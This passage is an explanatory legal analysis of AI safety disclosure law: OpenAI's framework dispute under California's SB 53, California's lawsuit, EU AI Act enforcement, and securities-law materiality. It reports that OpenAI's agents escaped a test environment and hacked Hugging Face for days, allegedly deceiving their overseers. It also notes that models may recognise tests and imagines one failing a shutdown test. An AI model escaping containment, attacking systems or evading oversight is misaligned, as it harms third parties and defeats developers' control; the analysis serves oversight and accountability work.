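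The result could be different if OpenAI's framework applied safeguards "unless testing has ruled out long-range autonomy", because any doubt left by a weak test would then count against OpenAI. If safeguards apply only "if the model has long-range autonomy", the state has to prove a fact that nobody can measure well. The company writes the rule, so it can choose the version that is harder to enforce. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but the section contains no such instruction for frameworks.

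The timing of OpenAI's clarification also matters. OpenAI had nothing further to do if the system card only explained what the framework already meant. But if the card added autonomy as a new condition, OpenAI had changed the rule and would have had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification. A court would then have to decide whether a change made in a system card could apply to the model that the card described.

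The strongest possible claim against OpenAI is that it breached its framework, because that claim depends mainly on the wording of a public document and good faith is no defence. The claim could still fail, because a breach would be hard to prove if a court preferred OpenAI's reading.

### Whether OpenAI misled anyone

OpenAI could have broken its framework while still describing the release accurately. Its spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", on the basis of proxy evaluations and internal expert judgement. This describes what the tests found, so if they found no such ability, it is true even if the model had it. Stating flatly that the model could not work independently for long periods would have been much riskier.

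OpenAI also disclosed the two main weaknesses of its position. It admitted that it lacked a definitive test, and it published its reading of the framework in its safety report, where critics could challenge it. The earlier model's benchmark results, which were the strongest evidence the Midas Project used against OpenAI, were also public.

The company faces more risk over its claim to have complied. Readers who are told that a model went through the "full testing and governance process" may assume the company applied its rules as written. That assurance could mislead them if the framework plainly required safeguards after a High rating and OpenAI adopted the narrower reading only when the rule became inconvenient. It could also mislead them if staff had run other tests that pointed towards autonomy and the company had mentioned only the reassuring ones. No public evidence shows that either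 happened.

Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires little of a company beyond choosing a safety plan, following it and being honest about it. OpenAI's openness about its evidence helps it meet the honesty requirement but does not show that it followed its plan.

### Whether OpenAI acted reasonably and in good faith

OpenAI's good faith matters only if it made a materially false or misleading statement. Judging it would then depend on records that outsiders have not seen. The most useful would be dated documents showing when OpenAI first read the framework as requiring both conditions. That reading would look sincere if staff had applied it before they knew the model's cybersecurity rating, but like an excuse if it first appeared in a discussion of how to keep the release on schedule.

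Whether OpenAI acted reasonably depends on what evidence it had and how it used it. The company can point out that no accepted test for long-range autonomy existed, that it used the best substitutes it had, and that a specialist committee reviewed the result. But the committee was internal, and the company already knew that an earlier model did well at working alone. A reasonable developer might have treated the question as unresolved and applied the safeguards anyway, or at least asked someone outside the company to check.

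The ambiguous wording makes OpenAI's reading easier to defend as an honest interpretation, but OpenAI wrote that wording and could have corrected it at any time before the release.

### What the Hugging Face intrusion changed

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state says in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

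 California Attorney General Rob Bonta also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

The intrusion weakened the argument OpenAI had used in February. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the two models involved, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had operated independently for days. OpenAI already rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Even on OpenAI's own reading of its framework, both conditions for the extra safeguards now seemed to be met, and Johnston asked where those safeguards were.

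Critics also argued that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to qualify. But Johnston noted that another part of the definition refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the standard, and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

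By July, a large developer in California was legally required to follow the framework it had published under SB 53, so Nolan's description of the framework as a voluntary commitment fit only its origins. If the published framework included the promise to halt, continuing to develop a Critical model without the required safeguards could break state law.

None of this proves that OpenAI's February statement was false or unreasonable. The statement concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, and the July attack involved newer models, which may have had capabilities that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The exception in SB 53 refers to what was reasonable "under the circumstances", which most naturally means the circumstances when the company made the statement.

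The July evidence could still matter in a more limited way. If investigators found that OpenAI had used the same proxy tests on both generations, and that the July models had also tested as lacking autonomy, that would suggest the tests were poor at detecting autonomy. To show that OpenAI had been unreasonable in February, the state would still need evidence that the company knew or should have known then that the tests were poor. If OpenAI claimed after July that the same tests were reliable, that would be much harder to defend.

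The intrusion also exposed a gap in the reporting rules. It happened during internal testing, so no transparency report was due, and it may not have been a critical safety incident either. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but it would have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk and that the test was not designed to elicit such behaviour. A cybersecurity test is designed to elicit hacking, but not necessarily an escape.

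In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and evaluate models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties might be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that could not afford them.

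### California's lawsuit

The state has come closest to testing these issues in court with a lawsuit the Attorney General filed on November 16 over the July attack and similar incidents. He had announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

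Some of the allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, when it was failing to follow its own internal policies. But instead of SB 53, the complaint's first page names a public nuisance statute and the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

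The choice affects what the state can win. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the state also wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more than the penalties.

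The older law may also make honest mistakes riskier. Under its ban on fraudulent practices, the state generally has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI might argue that legislators intended to protect reasonable, good-faith statements about catastrophic risk under every Californian law. The wording of SB 53 weighs against that argument, because its exception for such statements applies only to "this subdivision".

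The investigation shows how hard it can be to check a developer's account even with a subpoena. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It describes the company's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson disputed this in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), saying that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

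No court had ruled on any of these claims when the state sued. A ruling on OpenAI's statements about its test environments would help show how California judges treat safety assurances, but it might not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards that OpenAI left out in February.

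## The European Union: reports to the AI Office

California requires a developer to publish a summary of its safety assessments. A developer that has signed the European Union's Code of Practice must also send a much fuller report to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval. But if officials doubt the report, they can demand the evidence behind it and test the model themselves, and the Commission can fine the developer.

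### The duties in Article 55

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, apply to models with systemic risk, meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. California's threshold is ten times higher, so some models fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

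Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. Releasing a model under an open licence does not by itself exempt the developer (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

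The article does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. A provider can look for answers in a harmonised standard or a code of practice, and its choice affects how much it has to prove.

### Demonstrating compliance without a presumption

Under Article 55, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets the same presumption of conformity as it would for high-risk systems, but no harmonised standard covers the article's duties yet. Until one does, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Adherence to the code is evidence but creates no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can find it insufficient without having to rebut one.

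In practice the difference may be small. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, reports that the Commission will focus on whether providers that have signed up to the Code are keeping to it. But this is an enforcement policy, which the Commission can revise more easily than the Act. Signing the Code is also little evidence of compliance by itself. If Larch signed it and then skipped the tests, it could not claim to have adhered to the Code.

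Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code. They also warn that such companies may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Code is therefore likely to influence how officials judge even companies that rejected it.

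### The framework

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. It first requires a safety framework much like the ones leading developers already had. A signatory must define tiers of risk, justify them, and describe the safeguards each tier will need. It must also state when during development it will run lighter tests, and estimate when its models will reach a higher tier. Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

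The framework must also explain who in the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), focuses on this requirement because the Commission found that it most needed clarification. The Code divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division matters because a manager who wants to release a model on time should not be the only person checking whether it is safe.

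A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of adopting it, and must review the framework every year. One document could serve both Europe and California. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, but also on other material, including SB 53.

As in California, the company sets its own danger thresholds, but the Code is stricter about methods. It will often require methods that are at least state of the art, "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" by something simpler. Larch's multiple-choice test might be enough if the model did no better than guessing. A score of 58 against a threshold of 75 does not rule out the risk, so Larch would need a stronger test.

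### The model report

The signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith to speed up the release, but must then provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead.

The core of the document is the detailed justification the signatory must give for why the remaining risks are acceptable. The signatory must state how large a safety margin it has left for errors in its tests and for abilities it may have missed, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

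To meet this requirement, Larch would have to explain why 75 marks the start of danger and why a 17-point gap is wide enough when users may have search tools and unlimited attempts. Reporting only that 58 is less than 75 would not be enough.

The report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks. Read literally, this includes unfavourable ones that the signatory left out of its system card. The signatory must describe how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of people and other versions of the model. It must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more if the AI Office asks.

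The samples let officials see, for example, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused. But five samples are far too few to check a score on 100 questions, and the company draws them itself. They are more useful for helping officials decide what to ask for next.

These requirements would have changed the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which weak tests helped OpenAI. Under the Code, a company that has no definitive test for a dangerous ability must explain why the risk is acceptable despite that uncertainty. Weak tests make this explanation harder to defend. But to impose a fine, the Commission would still have to establish that the company had broken the Act.

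### When outsiders must test the model

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. They can do without them in two situations.

The first applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must create no materially different risks, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences likely to increase the danger. This saves a company from repeating expensive tests on a minor update. Companies release new flagship models because they score higher, so these models would usually fail the benchmark condition. If a model does qualify, a mistake in the reference model's assessment could carry over to it, as could happen between Anthropic's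 successive system cards.

A signatory may also go ahead without an external evaluator if it searched early and found no qualified one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must show in the Model Report that it met the conditions for the exception. California requires no such search. The Code makes a company look for an evaluator or explain why it needs none, but the value of an evaluation depends on its quality and the evaluator's access.

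### Updates after release

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined the report's justification. Suppose a company had released a model on the grounds that it could not work alone for long. If the model then carried out a cyberattack unsupervised for two days, the company would have to revise the report. If the company plans a change that would undermine the justification, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

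Incident reports are separate, and the Code sets deadlines for them of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The same event may have fallen outside California's definition of a critical safety incident.

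### What happens when the AI Office doubts a report

Officials can start with an informal discussion, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. Under Article 91, the Commission can then request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask Larch for every test run, the prompts and the settings. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Larch's lawyers may reply for it, but Larch remains fully responsible for what they write.

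If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the procedure. The Commission may request access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

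When logging is off, the company cannot learn the test questions and prepare the model for them. Outside testers who work with a developer's cooperation cannot easily prevent such preparation. Officials still depend on the company to supply the right version of the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested even with logging off.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with the provider, and whether they have had contracts with that provider or any other in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on conflicts of interest. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the developers, and the regulation does not automatically exclude them. The provider can object to an expert it considers unqualified or not independent enough.

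Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence on its face shows an infringement.

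### Fines for breaking the rules and for misleading answers

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the provider's commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

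The same maximum fine applies to breaching a safety duty, refusing access for an evaluation, and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding a breach. For high-risk systems, however, the maximum for misleading an authority is lower than the maximum for breaching a provider's main duties.

Article 101 also covers omissions more clearly than California's law does. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements, so Larch might lawfully stay silent about a failed test if the omission didn't make its other statements misleading. If the Commission formally asked for all of Larch's results, leaving that test out would make the answer incomplete, and the Commission could fine Larch even if the omission was careless.

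It is less clear whether this part of Article 101 applies to a false Model Report that a company sends without a formal request. Because the clause mentions misleading information right after requests under Article 91, the company could argue that it covers only replies to those requests. The Commission could argue that the wording has no such limit, or that the false report shows a breach of Article 55. It could also avoid the dispute by formally requesting the report under Article 91, since a company that sent the same false document again would clearly be supplying misleading information in reply to a request.

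Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to act, but each investigative step restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

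### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so officials have to check a model's release date as well as its maker.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose account is based partly on representing providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on August 26.

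One set of requests concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. These questions test whether a company does what its framework describes. The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data, so the total number of companies contacted is a poor measure of how many were asked about dangerous capabilities.

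The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and it is uncertain how much pressure they put on companies to answer. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. But Euractiv reported that a company that ignored the first request would get a second one, and would risk a fine only if it also ignored the second.

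In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology news site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, and that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control.

The Commission at first declined to name the companies it had contacted. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission was then reviewing the replies, and Arab48 noted that a request did not mean a company had broken the law. Mätzler reports that by early December the AI Office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. As far as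 is publicly known, the Commission has not yet used its powers to evaluate a model, order corrective measures or fine a provider.

### What the regulator receives and what the public can read

The Code requires signatories to publish far less than they send to the AI Office. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

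If Larch followed the Code, it would tell the AI Office that its test was multiple choice, with one attempt per question and no search tools. The public might learn only that Larch had tested for dangerous laboratory skills and judged the risk acceptable. Both accounts could be accurate, but only the AI Office would have enough detail to see that the test was too weak. Many companies publish more than the Code requires, as Anthropic does in its system cards.

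Keeping part of a report confidential makes sense because a full description of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and a company may be more candid if its competitors cannot read what it writes. But confidentiality leaves few people outside the company able to compare the summary with the evidence. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, but they usually have to rely on what they can observe themselves. If officials notice that a summary leaves out something important, their duty to protect business secrets limits what they can tell the public.

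A company can truthfully announce that it has given the AI Office a full report even if the Office has not finished reading it or is questioning the company about it in private. Some customers or investors may wrongly take the announcement as a sign of approval.

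## When a statement or an omission is misleading

A company can mislead readers with a true statement. United States securities law, which protects investors, has detailed rules for when a company is liable for this. The Supreme Court has developed many of them since the 1970s. California's ban on misleading safety statements uses some of the same words, so California courts may draw on these rulings, though they do not have to.

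The two most important provisions are Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under a 1934 law. Section 11 covers the registration statement, which a company must file with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Rule 10b-5 covers deceptive statements connected with the purchase or sale of shares, wherever the company makes them, so it can apply to a system card if investors use the card to value the company. Under both provisions, a company can be liable for a false or misleading statement about a material fact, meaning one that is important to investors. Under Section 11, it can also be liable for omitting a material fact that the law required it to include in the registration statement.

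### What counts as important

In 1969 National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC Industries, agreed with TSC's board to take over the company's assets in exchange for National's own securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's influence over TSC and about the value of the offer. A federal appeals court agreed with Northway, ruling that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

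In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test as too easy to meet. It held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the fact would have changed the vote, only that it would probably have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" that shareholders had. The Court feared that under a lower standard, managers worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

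The total mix can be hard to judge even when everyone agrees on the numbers. An investment bank had called National's offer fair, partly because it gave TSC's shareholders a substantial premium over the market price. The prices printed in the joint statement implied a 22% premium on TSC's common shares. But the offer included warrants, rights to buy shares later, which the bank had valued at about $3.50 each when their market price was $5.25. At the bank's value, the premium was 2%. The appeals court concluded that the companies had published only the good news.

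The Supreme Court was not convinced that this omission was misleading as a matter of law. TSC's shares had risen since the companies set the terms, perhaps because of the offer. At the bank's lower value, the premium was still 14% over the earlier share price. The Court left most disputes of this kind to a trial, because they depend on what a reasonable person would infer from the facts. Test scores raise a similar problem. Larch's 58 looks reassuring next to its danger line of 75, but less so if the company's previous model scored 20.

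### Events that may never happen

The TSC test is easiest to apply to settled facts, but a safety assessment is mostly about possible events. In the leading case on uncertain events, a company called Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks. In December 1978, its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks were not material until the two sides had agreed on the price and structure of the deal. It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing the probability that the event will happen against its likely magnitude for the company. Being bought out is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so talks about it can be material even though most such talks fail.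 By the same reasoning, an AI company's investors may need to know about a possible disaster even if it is unlikely.

One argument for the rule Basic proposed was that news of tentative talks might mislead investors into treating the deal as certain. The Court, quoting another judge, replied that this "assumes that investors are nitwits". A developer that hides a worrying but uncertain test result because readers might overreact could expect a similar answer.

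Basic's side also argued that negotiations need secrecy. The Court accepted that the need for secrecy might affect when a company has to speak, but said it had no bearing on whether the information was important to investors. A developer may likewise have a good reason to keep a model's weaknesses confidential, but that does not make them immaterial or allow the developer to deny them.

The Court also held that a fact does not become material just because the company denied it. If Larch says it ran 41 tests when it ran 40, the statement is false but probably too trivial to support a claim.

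### A 2% chance of losing $300 billion

Suppose that a company worth $1.5 trillion learns that one of its models has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $300 billion in damages and lost business. The expected loss is $6 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value. The company might argue that investors would not care about a loss that small, since its share price often moves by more than that in a day.

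But very different situations can have the same expected loss:

| What the company faces | Expected loss | Share of company value | Outcome for someone with $10,000 in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain cost of $6 billion | $6 billion | 0.4% | Loses $40 |
| A 2% chance of losing $300 billion | $6 billion | 0.4% | 2% chance of losing $2,000 |
| A 0.4% chance of losing everything | $6 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% chance of losing $10,000 |

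An investor with a small stake in hundreds of companies might treat these cases as roughly equal, but one with most of their savings in this company could reasonably find the last case far more alarming than the first. The Court's remarks about small companies and mergers suggest that judges will also give extra weight to an event that could end the company.

The expected loss also doesn't account for what investors already believe. If they already assume a 2% risk, the company's estimate adds almost nothing to the total mix of information. If they assume 0.1%, the estimate raises their expected loss from $300 million to $6 billion. If they assume 5%, it lowers their expected loss.

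The estimate is also uncertain, because nobody can measure the risk of a new kind of disaster the way an insurer measures the risk of car accidents. If the company's experts give estimates from 0.5% to 10%, the expected loss ranges from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, or 0.1% to 2% of the company's value. The discovery may also cast doubt on the company's other models and on the tests that missed the danger. An investor might care more about this doubt than about the original 2%.

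None of this proves that the risk is material. If the company had already described similar dangers in detail, a court might find that one more estimate added little. *Basic* requires courts to weigh probability and magnitude, but it sets no percentage above which a risk becomes material. The Court also warned against treating any single fact as always decisive.

The calculation also leaves out most of the harm to other people. If the disaster did $5 trillion of damage to the public, shareholders could lose no more than the $1.5 trillion their shares are worth. That harm affects the share price only through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers, so a risk can be minor for investors even when it is serious for everyone else.

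### Warning signs without statistical proof

Evidence of danger often consists of a few reports, too few to rule out coincidence. Matrixx Initiatives had this problem with Zicam, a cold remedy that made up about 70% of its sales, according to Midpage's case summary, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Matrixx had received medical reports suggesting that Zicam could destroy users' sense of smell, but it publicly played down the risk. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports* records that its shares fell by nearly a quarter in a single day in February 2004, from $13.05 to $9.94.

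When shareholders sued, Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. It said that a company required to disclose every complaint would flood investors with unreliable information. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in March 2011, but that did not make every complaint material. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains that "something more" than the existence of reports is needed, and that it can come from their source, content and context. The law firm WilmerHale points out that the Court did not define the phrase further. The shareholders had done enough by describing reports that plausibly indicated a reliable causal link. The ruling allowed their lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether Matrixx had committed fraud.

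A developer cannot dismiss three alarming test runs just because there were only three. The runs would be stronger evidence if experienced biologists had watched the model solve a hard laboratory problem each time, and much weaker evidence if a scoring error explained all three.

SCOTUSblog's plain-English summary of *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* says that a drug company's failure to make such reports public can be fraud. This is correct, but Akin Gump notes that a company has to disclose even material reports only if it has said something about the product that would be misleading without them. Matrixx had done so by calling any suggestion of a link "completely unfounded and misleading". According to HBW Insight (2011), a trade publication, the Court observed that companies can control what they have to disclose by controlling what they say.

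### Half-truths and silence

The Court applied that idea strictly in a case about fuel storage. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was shrinking, and its shares fell about 41%.

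Moab Partners, an investor in Macquarie Infrastructure, argued that the company's silence was fraudulent because an SEC rule called Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their income. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that breaking Item 303 is not enough by itself to violate Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits companies from omitting material facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must therefore identify a statement and show how the omission made it misleading.

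A half-truth is a statement that is true as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. A pure omission is silence that has no particular meaning in the circumstances. The Court gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. Telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, and telling them nothing is a pure omission. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

Suppose Larch's model fails a test of whether it obeys an instruction to shut down. If Larch has never said anything about shutdown or the model's controllability, its silence is probably a pure omission. If Larch writes that the model "passed our shutdown test in March" but leaves out that the model failed a harder version in April, it has told a half-truth. Most real cases fall between these. If Larch had written only that "our testing found no serious loss of control", a court would have to decide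 whether that sentence covers shutdown, and whether one failure was serious enough to make it misleading.

*Macquarie* offers little help with such cases, because the Court declined to say what counts as a "statement made" or when a statement becomes a half-truth. It also left open whether the other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. The ruling did not end Moab's lawsuit, which returned to the Second Circuit as *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie* and included claims about half-truths concerning the storage business. The SEC can still act against a company that ignores Item 303, even if investors cannot sue over the silence.

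### Opinions

Most conclusions in a safety assessment are opinions, because the tests rarely prove them. The leading case on opinions involved Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes. Omnicare said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking illegal payments from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued it under section 11.

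Omnicare had said it believed it was complying with the law. Pension funds argued that this was an untrue statement of fact if Omnicare had broken the law, even if the belief was sincere. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). For example, a chief executive who says her company's TVs have the highest resolution available has made a false statement if a competitor has released a sharper one, even if she didn't know. If she says she believes they have the highest resolution, and does believe it, her statement is true even though the belief is wrong.

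The Court nevertheless found three ways in which an opinion can make a company liable. First, an opinion is false if the speaker does not hold it, because "I believe" is a claim about the speaker's mind. Second, an opinion can contain a false fact. If the executive adds that her televisions are sharpest "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack, and there is no such patent, she can be liable. Third, an opinion can mislead because the company leaves out how it reached that opinion or what it knew at the time, since readers may reasonably assume that a company looked into a matter before giving its view.

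Morgan Lewis' *Omnicare Decision Clarifies Grounds for Section 11 Liability* quotes the Court's example of an opinion that can mislead by omission. A company writes, "We believe our conduct is lawful," without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere and even correct, but investors would expect it to rest on a meaningful legal inquiry. A developer's opinion about safety similarly suggests that people with the right expertise examined the model.

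Investors cannot win just by finding evidence against the opinion, because reasonable people know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence. The law firm White & Case notes that investors must identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, which the Court called "no small task". Reasonable people also read an opinion together with the warnings and qualifications around it. Omnicare had mentioned official concern about payments like those it received, but allegedly left out that one of its lawyers had warned of a heightened legal risk in one contract. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the funds had a valid claim about such omissions.

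*Omnicare* was a section 11 case, but several federal appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to lawsuits under Rule 10b-5. That matters for AI developers because they publish many of their safety opinions outside registration statements.

### Vague praise

Lawyers call a claim puffery when it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In *Omnicare*, the Court said the claim about television resolution was not puffery, because anyone could check it. "We are passionate about safety" is puffery, because no test could show that it is false. A single untested model, however, would disprove the claim that "outside experts test every model before release."

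Many words in safety documents, such as "robust", "rigorous" and "extensive", are harder to classify because they are vague by themselves but can become more definite in context. If Larch's framework says that rigorous testing includes a trial with human volunteers, and its system card then says the testing was rigorous, a reader can reasonably expect that a trial took place. A company also has a weaker puffery defence when it uses such a word to answer a specific question. If an analyst asks whether anyone monitors the model overnight, and an executive replies that monitoring is robust, the reply sounds like a yes.

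### Predictions

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies extra protection for predictions. Investors cannot win a lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as one and gives meaningful warnings about what could make the outcome different. Even without such warnings, investors have to prove that the company actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The protection does not apply when the SEC sues.

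Warnings about a forecast have to be specific. Readers learn little from "AI is unpredictable" about why a particular forecast might fail. A warning can itself mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

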